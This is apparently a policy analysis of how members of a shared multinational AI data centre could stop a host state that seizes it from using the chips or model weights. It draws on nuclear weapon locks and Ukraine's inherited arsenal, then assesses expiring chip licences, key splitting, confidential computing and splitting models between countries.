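Buyers responded by looking for other suppliers, though they could not switch quickly. *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) describes an agreement between Ukraine's defence ministry and two Finnish companies, ICEYE and Nokia, to explore a satellite system under Ukraine's control. The first satellites should launch in 2028. Shares in Eutelsat, the French company that owns the rival OneWeb network, rose sharply.

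OneWeb has about 600 satellites, compared with Starlink's more than 11,000, and has already sold all its available capacity in Ukraine, according to Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink*. The EU's planned network, IRIS², is due to launch its first satellites in 2029. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, expects Ukraine to get access to GOVSATCOM, which pools existing European government satellites, from 2027, but he rates it below IRIS² (Vivdych 2026, *EU defense commissioner*). Ukraine would also have to replace its terminals. In the meantime, it has continued to fly drones on Starlink.

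The supplier suffered little at first because its customers had nowhere else to go, but it will probably lose business several years later. That delay makes misuse tempting. But each use of the switch gives buyers a reason to build alternatives, which will make the switch less effective when a supplier needs it against an actual thief.

Eutelsat's chief executive, Jean-François Fallacher, used the episode to promote his company's approach, in which the board, and not the chief executive alone, would decide whether to cut off a country. The members of the shared data centre could go further and require four of their five votes before anyone disabled the chips. This would protect a lawful host from one hostile partner, although a seizer could take advantage of the time needed for a vote. But whichever member's company physically operated the switch could ignore the vote, so the custody argument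 would apply to the switch too.

### The three mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Speed | Need for a connection | Known result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock command | Seconds, once the message arrives | The machine must be able to receive the message | Melitopol harvesters reportedly would not start; their later fate is unclear. Nobody has tested ASML's shut-off in a seizure | The seizer can take the machine offline first or try to get around the lock |
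| Withheld service | Immediate | The machine needs the connection to do its job | Russian units lost Starlink in February 2026 and began deploying poorer substitutes within days | The seizer can find another provider, and the supplier can cut off lawful customers |
| Withheld maintenance | Weeks to decades | None | Iran kept some F-14s flying for decades, but far fewer than it had bought | The seizer can dismantle some machines to repair others, or buy parts elsewhere |

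## Have codes on nuclear weapons held against the people who had the weapons?

SpaceX could cut off Russian units because it still controlled the satellites. The owner of a nuclear bomb stored in a foreign bunker has no such service to withdraw, so the barrier has to be in the weapon itself. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with *permissive action links*, coded locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

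There is no public record of anyone using a nuclear weapon against the wishes of whoever held the codes. There is also no public record of a determined attempt, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the locks and how much to people's other reasons for leaving the weapons alone.

### Why the United States locked its own bombs

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces across western Europe. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody until war began, but some were already on allied aircraft ready to take off. Late that year members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew recalled finding American bombs on West German planes. In an account that Gizmodo quotes, he advised the American guard to "shoot at those things and don't worry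 about it" if the guard feared misuse.

A State Department memorandum from early 1961 summarises the committee's study, which covered 15 installations in eight countries. The committee regarded American custody as fictional. It also opposed a plan to put 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey, partly because of the country's political instability. An American survey of NATO bases from April 1962, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, found that allied personnel worked very closely with the armed planes and missiles and helped to enforce the rule that no American could be alone with a weapon.

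At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, chairman Chet Holifield said the allies had custody in practice and the United States had "just a token custody on our part". Agnew had suggested an electronic device, with Americans holding the master control, in case someone seized the weapons in what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt".

President Kennedy had already approved the idea in June. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American forces. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had listed four possible aims for such a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

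1. Stop a deranged individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using the weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make the weapons unusable if an organised group or a foreign power seized them.

Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorized use by troops. He wrote that the fourth aim, protection against a foreign state, "cannot be fully achieved" without further development. Later American locks are more advanced, but their details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how close they come to that aim.

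Wiesner also pointed out that commanders could keep the numbers at any level, from a distant headquarters down to the American officer guarding the weapon. The lock adds less protection beyond the guard's own when the numbers are kept closer to the weapon.

Keeping the codes far from the weapons is also risky. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that a rushed locking device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. Holifield's group had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The committee wanted locks on weapons that allies could reach, but doubted that weapons on American ships needed them.

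### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

Ukraine is the main example of a state that had custody of nuclear weapons it could not launch. It did not seize them, but was left with them when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Soviet strategic weapons were then in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, by then separate countries.

*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) describes Ukraine's share of the Soviet arsenal as the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It included 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts the total at 1,900 strategic warheads, but the exact number is uncertain because counts of the cruise missiles range from 588 to more than 1,000. Ukraine also had at least 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992.

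Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president on 25 December 1991 and gave Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, the briefcase for authorising a nuclear strike, as Budjeryn recounts in *Denuclearization Again*. Yeltsin shared launch authority with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the former Soviet republics' joint forces. An agreement that month also required the Russian president to get the consent of the Ukrainian, Kazakh and Belarusian leaders before using the weapons. Ukraine therefore had a formal veto, but the command system ran directly to Moscow.

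Three kinds of control came apart in Ukraine:

| Control | What it involves | Who had it in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Guarding the weapons and keeping others away from them | Units on Ukrainian territory |
| Administrative | Supplying, paying and appointing the people who look after them | Moscow at first, then increasingly Ukraine |
| Operational | Ordering a launch that the missiles will carry out | Moscow |

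Ukraine at first announced that it meant to gain operational control of the weapons as well, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It did not get that far, but in mid-1993 many of the missile units, including units with physical custody of warheads, took Ukrainian military oaths, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. After that, Moscow could hardly have removed the warheads without Ukraine's agreement.

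The Belfer Center also judges that Ukraine had the scientific and technological capacity to develop what it lacked "in a relatively short time". Writers on the case often estimate that full operational control would have taken 12 to 18 months. Ukraine never took that control, so neither judgement was tested. They are plausible partly because a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, had built some of the missiles.

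Kazakhstan would have found it much harder. It had 1,040 warheads on 104 missiles but no missile industry, and most officers in its missile units were Slavs whose loyalty the new state could not rely on. Budjeryn thinks seizing and retargeting the missiles would have been nearly impossible. How long a code delays whoever has the weapon therefore depends partly on the engineers and soldiers available to them.

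### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, four and a half years after the Soviet Union ended. If the estimate that Ukraine needed 12 to 18 months to learn to use the weapons is right, it had at least three times that long. The codes can therefore explain why Ukraine could not use the weapons in 1992, but not why it still had not learned to use them by the time they were gone.

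One reason is that Ukraine had not set out to be a nuclear power. In 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, its parliament declared that the country would become nuclear-free. Some politicians later changed their minds, but Budjeryn argues that Ukraine's claims to own the weapons were not an attempt to keep a nuclear deterrent.

Money was another obstacle for Ukraine. Warheads and missiles need regular maintenance, and the country's economy was collapsing. An article in the Kyiv Post says that Ukraine had the expertise to develop and maintain the weapons but would probably have lacked the resources.

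Russia and the United States also pressed Ukraine to disarm. Washington would recognise Ukraine diplomatically only if it promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, which made it hard for a new one to claim that its weapons were legitimate.

Ukraine's parliament held out for better terms. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* describes an April 1993 statement in which 162 politicians set 13 conditions for ratifying START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The conditions included security assurances, foreign aid and compensation for the nuclear material. The politicians also said Ukraine would dismantle only 42% of its warheads.

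In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send all the warheads to Russia in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations, American aid and security assurances. That December Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders.

Ukraine could bargain for all this with weapons it was unable to fire. The United States at first wanted Russia alone to take over the Soviet Union's START obligations. But the missiles stood on other countries' territory, and Budjeryn points out that those countries could have refused to admit inspectors and obstructed the removal. In May 1992 the Lisbon Protocol made Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus parties to START, and they promised to join the NPT.

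Custody of the weapons did not guarantee a state the concessions it wanted, though. In the spring of 1992 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, claimed that his country was a "temporary" nuclear state, perhaps to win an American security guarantee. He gave up the claim in May without getting one. He also wanted American investment, including an oil deal with Chevron, so he had reasons not to prolong the dispute.

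The codes didn't settle who owned the weapons either. At the signing of the Lisbon Protocol, Russia stated that it already considered Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to be non-nuclear states. Ukraine replied that, as a successor of the Soviet Union, it had a right to the weapons and was giving them up voluntarily. The protocol left the question open. Moscow's launch codes gave the governments time to reach an agreement, but Moscow still had to negotiate because Ukraine had custody of the weapons.

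Ukraine lost its bargaining power when it gave up its warheads, much as an oil company does once it has built a plant. Ukraine could not get the warheads back, and Russia could at any time break the promises it had made in exchange. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

### Incirlik in 2016

On 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. At the time, the United States was storing about 50 B61 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey, according to unofficial reports cited in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016). B61 bombs have permissive action links. According to Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey*, the bombs at Incirlik were on racks in underground vaults, and American forces were responsible for their security.

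The coup attempt caused alarm despite the locks on the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up in a Middle East crisis* (2016) reports that the base was an operational centre of the attempt and that the government arrested its Turkish commander. The 3,000 American personnel had orders to stay inside the gates. The government also closed the base to air traffic and cut its power for about a week.

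There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. The Americans had custody of the vaults, but for a time Turkey controlled the electricity and the airspace, so the Americans could not have flown the weapons out without Turkey's permission.

Even with a lock, a host or rebel group that cannot detonate a bomb could also keep it, bargain over it or study its design. The United States had already strengthened the fence and guard posts around the vaults against terrorists. The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016) reports growing doubt that such measures could make up for the vaults' location, 68 miles from Syria. The congressional committee had raised a similar objection to missiles in Turkey 55 years earlier.

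### What carries over to AI

The closest AI equivalent of a permissive action link would be a chip that does not run without a code from outside. If the chips in the five-country data centre had such a lock and the host's engineers needed 18 months to get round it, the other four members would have that time to negotiate, impose sanctions or get the chips back.

The same 18-month delay hurts someone who has seized chips more than someone who has seized warheads, because chips go out of date much faster. The delay takes up 6% of a warhead's life if it lasts 25 years with upkeep, and 30% of a chip's if it is useful for five years.

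Chips, like warheads, need specialists, but they need them more continuously. A warhead in a vault can frighten an enemy, so Ukraine could bargain with the warheads it held even though it could not launch them. An AI system does useful work only while its chips run, which takes staff every day. Locked chips would still have some bargaining value, because the host could refuse to return them.

Model weights differ from warheads because the host can copy them. When Ukraine sent a warhead to Russia, it no longer had it, and both governments could count the warheads that left. A host that returned the storage drives could keep a copy, and no inspector could be sure that it hadn't. An agreement like the one Ukraine signed in 1994 could therefore recover the chips but not the model. The delay is also less useful for a model, because the other members cannot use the time to take the weights away.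 A readable copy would also run on chips that the other members have never controlled.

The members of a shared project would also have to decide where to keep the codes, as Wiesner's commanders did. Soldiers who seized the chips might also take any codes kept at the site for convenience, but if the codes were kept abroad, a broken connection could stop everyone's work on an ordinary day. Lemnitzer's worry was more serious, because his forces might have needed the weapons within minutes. Most training runs can wait a few hours for a code, so an AI project can keep its codes farther away than an army can.

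## Could AI chips be made to stop working after a seizure?

A nuclear weapon stays locked until someone means to use it, but the chips in a working data centre run day and night. Soldiers who seized the chips would find them already unlocked, so a one-time code would not protect them. Researchers have therefore proposed an *expiring licence*, a signed permission that a chip must renew at intervals to keep working.

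### How an expiring licence works

The authority that issues the licences signs them with a private key, which is a secret number. Each chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to produce one, so someone who reads the public key out of a seized chip still can't forge a licence.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version:

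1. The chip's owner sends the authority the chip's identity number.
2. The authority writes a short file containing that number, a serial number for the licence and the amount of work the chip may do, and then signs it.
3. The chip checks the signature and its own identity number. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, so nobody can use a licence twice or copy it to another chip.
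4. The chip adds the permitted work to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for a new licence and does no more computing until it has one.

Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for six to eight days on a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the meter could also count energy used or data moved through memory. Counting several of these at once would make the meter harder to fool.

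Some designs slow the chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. In the shared data centre, that would leave the host with the equivalent of about 1,000 of its 100,000 chips.

An expiring licence still disables a chip if the seizer cuts its network cables, which would block a lock command. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a dead man's switch and argues that it is the only workable approach, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips.

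An ordinary network failure would also cut off renewals. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the owner has time to fetch new ones by satellite link or carry them in on a storage device.

### How long a seizer could run the chips

Suppose four of the five members must sign each 30-day licence, and all the chips renew on the same day. A seizure at a random moment leaves the host 15 days of use on average and 30 at most.

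A host that plans a seizure will wait until the chips have just renewed, so that it gets almost the full 30 days of use. The members can prevent this by staggering the renewals so that about 3,300 chips renew each day. Then, whenever the host seizes the site, it loses about 3,300 chips a day and gets the equivalent of 15 days' use of the whole site.

The host could also save up licences. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that the authority issue each new licence only after the chip sends a signed report showing that it has used the previous one. Without this check, every spare licence would give the host another 30 days of use.

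In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its licence. In the 2025 design, each licence is tied to a random number that the chip has just generated, so an old licence would not work after a restart. Staff who cut the power as the soldiers arrived would leave the host with chips that don't run. But an ordinary power failure would have the same effect, and the site would be idle until four members had signed again.

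The signing rule has a similar drawback, since two members can stop a lawful host by refusing to sign, just as they can stop a seizer. The next two tables show how the licence period and the number of signatures affect this risk. They assume that each member has a 2% chance of missing any renewal, whether through a dispute, a change of government or a lost key, and that these failures are independent.

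With four of five signatures:

| Licence period | Average use after a random seizure | Longest use | Chance of a stoppage within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 18% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 4.5% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1.5% |

With 30-day licences:

| Signatures needed | Partners the host must win over after a seizure | Refusals that halt the project | Chance of a stoppage within a year |
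|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |

The 2% figure is arbitrary, and real refusals would not be independent, because a quarrel that turns one member against the project will often involve another. Even so, requiring all five signatures looks unworkable, and weekly licences would be risky unless the members were very reliable.

A lock that worked would also make seizure less attractive to the host. In the nationalization example, the host faced $4.1 billion of losses and expected to gain $3 billion from its partners' share, so it needed just over a 1% chance of a $100 billion lead in AI to make the seizure worthwhile. If the $3 billion assumed five years of use and the licences ran out after one month, the share would be worth only about $50 million, and the host would need a chance of just over 4%. That would deter some hosts, but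 not one that expected a month of sole control to be decisive.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

Nobody sells an AI chip with a lock like this, but parts of the technology are already in use. Modern AI chips have *secure boot*, which means they start only with firmware (built-in low-level software) that the manufacturer has signed. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2021 Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products.

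Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chipmaker could build a robust licence check in about six months and add it to existing chips through a firmware update. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It gave signing by several governments a lower rating, speculative.

A more ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which checks everything going in and out. The guarantee processor could stop the AI chip unless the owner installed an approved update at regular intervals, such as every three months. Either the owner alone or a group of states could have the power to approve updates.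 The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security.

| Part | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | On sale |
| Paid licences that unlock processor features | Sold by Intel |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Measuring a chip's power use from outside | Prototype |
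| Expiring licences for AI chips | Designs only |
| Sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor | Designs only |
| Licences that several governments must sign | Concept only |

The prototypes monitor chips but do not stop them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to build guarantees into their leading designs. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. If chipmakers had started at the end of 2026, chips without guarantees would have remained useful for that work until sometime between 2030 and 2034.

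Adding separate parts to existing chips would be faster, but whoever seized the chips could remove the parts more easily. A firmware update would be faster still, but it would rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

### What the lock would have to withstand

Anyone who holds a chip can try to alter it. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has interfered with it, while tamper-responsive hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when someone tries to interfere.

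*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper-evident hardware is good enough for AI treaties because inspectors could detect interference, much as they do with nuclear material. That makes sense for a state that wants to cheat in secret, but the host of the shared data centre has already sent soldiers and loses little if its former partners learn that it has also opened the chips. O'Gara and colleagues call this an "openly adversarial" setting, where attackers spend heavily and don't care if they are discovered. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that guarantees about how chips will be used in future require an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get round the controls.

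Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small locks across each chip, and each lock controls a simple operation that the chip needs. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand locks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Petrie designed the locks mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion and no state backing, and he treats a state that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case.

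States have laboratories that can alter individual chips, but according to the taxonomy, altering thousands of them is economically implausible even for a state. The greater danger, in its assessment, is that someone weakens the lock during design or manufacture, which would put the flaw in every chip. It also describes Petrie's locks, at about 40,000 transistors each, as probably too small to include protection against subtler attacks.

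The host might not need all 100,000 chips, since a few thousand could run a model it already had. Nobody knows whether a state would need weeks or years to break that many locks, because no finished lock exists to test. By contrast, the estimate that Ukraine would have needed 12 to 18 months to control its inherited missiles concerned existing weapons.

### Who holds the signing keys

Petrie argued in 2024 that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because they have commercial reasons not to refuse one. He suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of the group, which would also protect the system if a thief stole one key.

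But the manufacturer has another key for signing firmware. In the 2024 design, the authority's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could issue a version that accepts different signatures or skips the check. If the manufacturer were American, the US government could try to order it to do so. The members' four-of-five rule would then depend on a company that has no vote and on the government that regulates it.

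Petrie's later design fixes the public keys in the chip's circuits, where no firmware update can change them, not even one from the manufacturer. But the members also could not replace a key on existing chips after a theft or after one of them left the project. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private keys, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.

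A government can also compel the people who hold the licence keys. If a public agency in each of the five countries holds one key, each government can legally compel only one signature. This protection would be weaker if several members stored their keys with the same cloud company. The company's home state could claim authority over its operations abroad and might obtain enough signatures to run the chips on its own. The members should therefore check which country each storage company belongs to, as well as where it keeps the keys.

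States may also suspect that the lock contains a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. For rival blocs, they suggest installing two guarantee processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. The second processor might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. They advise against letting one bloc build the only guarantee processor for another, because the builder could use a deliberate flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

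### Nvidia, China and Congress

China raised a similar suspicion on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging local companies from buying the H20.

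Nvidia has also opposed kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post on 5 August 2025 that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could turn off. Ukraine's trouble with Starshield in October 2026 showed buyers that a supplier's control can hurt a lawful customer.

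Nvidia has been more willing to accept monitoring. In December 2025 it announced optional software, later called Fleet Intelligence, that reports the condition and location of chips. Nvidia said at the time that its chips had no kill switches, and the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the company could not switch off chips even if it found they had been smuggled.

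Martin's (2026) *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. The customer installs the software, so someone who seized the chips could remove it.

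Congress has concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, says that version required location checks. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it did not require chipmakers to add location tracking or remote shutdown.

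Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the version now before Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending.

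The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Neither bill, as reported, would require chips to stop working when they lack permission to run.

Location tracking would do little against a host that seizes a data centre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the time the chip takes to reply sets a maximum distance between them. This can reveal that someone has moved a chip from Malaysia to China. Seized chips that stay in the same building would pass the check as long as the host left them connected.

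## Can encryption keep an AI model from whoever holds the servers?

Expiring licences would lock only the chips at a seized site, so the host could still run an unencrypted copy of the weights elsewhere. To prevent this, the other four members would have to encrypt the weights and keep the host from getting the key.

### Splitting the key

If one member held the whole key, the others would depend on that member. *Threshold secret sharing* (Shamir, 1979) divides a secret into shares. A set number of shares is enough to reconstruct the secret, but with one fewer, every possible value is still equally likely.

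Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and any two points determine the line. Holder 1 has the value 10 and holder 2 has 2, a fall of 8, which is the same as a rise of 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 subtracts 3 from 10, so the secret is 7.

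Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 if the random number were 10, 1 if it were 9, and so on through all 11 possibilities, so Holder 1 has learned nothing about the secret.

For a higher threshold, the scheme uses a curve instead of a line. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* gives the general rule that a threshold of *t* needs a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. The five countries want four shares to be enough, so they would use a cubic. They would encrypt the weights with an ordinary key and split only the key, using a prime about 77 digits long instead of the prime 11.

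Organisations already split keys this way. According to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, any five of seven keyholders can rebuild the root key that secures the internet's domain name system if a disaster destroys the sites where it is normally kept.

If soldiers seize the drives that store the encrypted weights, the host has one share of the key and needs three more to decrypt them. But this protects the model only while it is stored. To use it, the members have to rebuild the key and decrypt the weights for chips in the host's building.

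### Where a model becomes readable

An AI model answers a question by combining it with the model's weights in billions of multiplications, which ordinary chips can do only with unencrypted numbers. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that during this computation the weights sit unencrypted in memory, where someone with enough administrative privileges or physical access can read them. Training also exposes the weights, because the chips update them throughout.

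According to *CloakLM* (2026), deployed models are especially exposed to theft because they run in many places and their weights stay the same across millions of requests. Someone who copies the weights once during that time has the whole model.

Researchers have proposed three ways to narrow this gap.

### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* means running software in a protected part of a chip so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware encrypts the protected memory with keys that the operator never has. It can also sign a report on the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The members could combine this with their split key:

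1. The host's staff start the machines in protected mode.
2. The hardware signs its report with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Each member checks that the report matches the software they all agreed on.
4. Four members send their shares, in encrypted form, into the protected area, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.

The host's staff can then run the machines without seeing the model.

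The slowdown from this protection can now be small. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server, which had eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Answering queries was about 1–3% slower with well-configured software and 30–40% slower with standard software. Training was 10–13% slower. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business.

Chrapek and Copik's *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found 11.5–20.2% when many users sent requests at once. A large training run would probably lose more than these figures suggest, because it spans many servers. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and expect protecting traffic between servers to be harder. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected area to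 a rack of 72 chips, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

The members would have to trust the chip manufacturers, whose built-in keys authenticate the hardware. They would also have to trust that the host cannot break into machines in its own building, which the manufacturers do not promise. Nvidia aims to stop "basic physical attacks" but lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

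Nvidia's protected mode on these chips also depends on a main processor from Intel or AMD. In October 2025 both companies responded to university research showing that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the processor's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope and that the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

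These limits are reasonable for the usual customer, who rents machines from a cloud company with guards, locked rooms and a reputation to lose, but after a seizure the guards work for whoever seized the machines. Intel advises anyone relying on its processors to understand how well the machines are physically protected, and suggests that owners prove which machines they control. In the five-country data centre, that proof would no longer show who controls the machines once the soldiers arrived, because the signed report describes the software, not who is in the building.

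The host would also need to break into only one group of machines with the model loaded to get the weights, whereas it would have to defeat thousands of licence locks to unlock a useful number of chips. Breaking the protection might still take the host time and skilled people, but the members could not count on any particular delay.

### Splitting the model between countries

A large model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Sites in different countries can each hold some of the layers, so no site has the whole model.

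The five members could keep their four-of-five rule by cutting the model into ten equal pieces and giving copies of each piece to a different pair of countries, so that every country holds four pieces. Any four countries would have all ten between them, while any three would lack the piece held only by the other two. A country that seized the site it hosts would have 40% of the model, and the others could stop sending it activations.

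Splitting the model is weaker than splitting a key. Three shares of a four-share key reveal nothing, but three countries that pooled their pieces would have 90% of the model. They could train a replacement for the missing tenth, probably for much less than a new model would cost.

Splitting a model among machines that are far apart slows it down. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, divided a 30-billion-weight model among three machines. Network transfer took 17.8% of the running time when the machines were in one data centre and 56.6% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The internet links were slow, and governments could pay for much faster ones, but the speed of light would still cause some delay between distant machines.

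Light takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres through optical fibre. If four sites that far apart took turns processing each token (a word or part of a word), the token would spend 120 milliseconds in transit, so a user would get at most about eight tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with. But a system that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need 20 minutes for transit alone.

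Software can offset some of the delay by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip. In a simulation with a small model on two machines, *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) found that this and other improvements kept the system responsive at delays of up to 100 milliseconds per hop, while without them it became too slow beyond about 25 milliseconds. Each figure came from a single run.

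Training is harder to split because it moves far more data between chips. If the members trained the model at one site, that site would have had a complete copy before they split it. Splitting can also expose users' questions, because the activations can sometimes be decoded into the original text, according to *LLM-Redactor* (2026).

### Computing without decrypting

*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. In principle, the host could run the whole model without being able to read it.

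Most of this research protects the user rather than the model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes two versions of encrypted inference, one that encrypts the weights and one that encrypts the questions. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the second, so its server holds readable weights.

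*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) gives some of the newest speed figures, for a system that leaves the model's weights unencrypted. The system took 94.5 seconds on one H100, or 25.3 seconds on eight, just to process a 128-token question with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Leading models are far larger, and encrypting the weights as well would add to the time.

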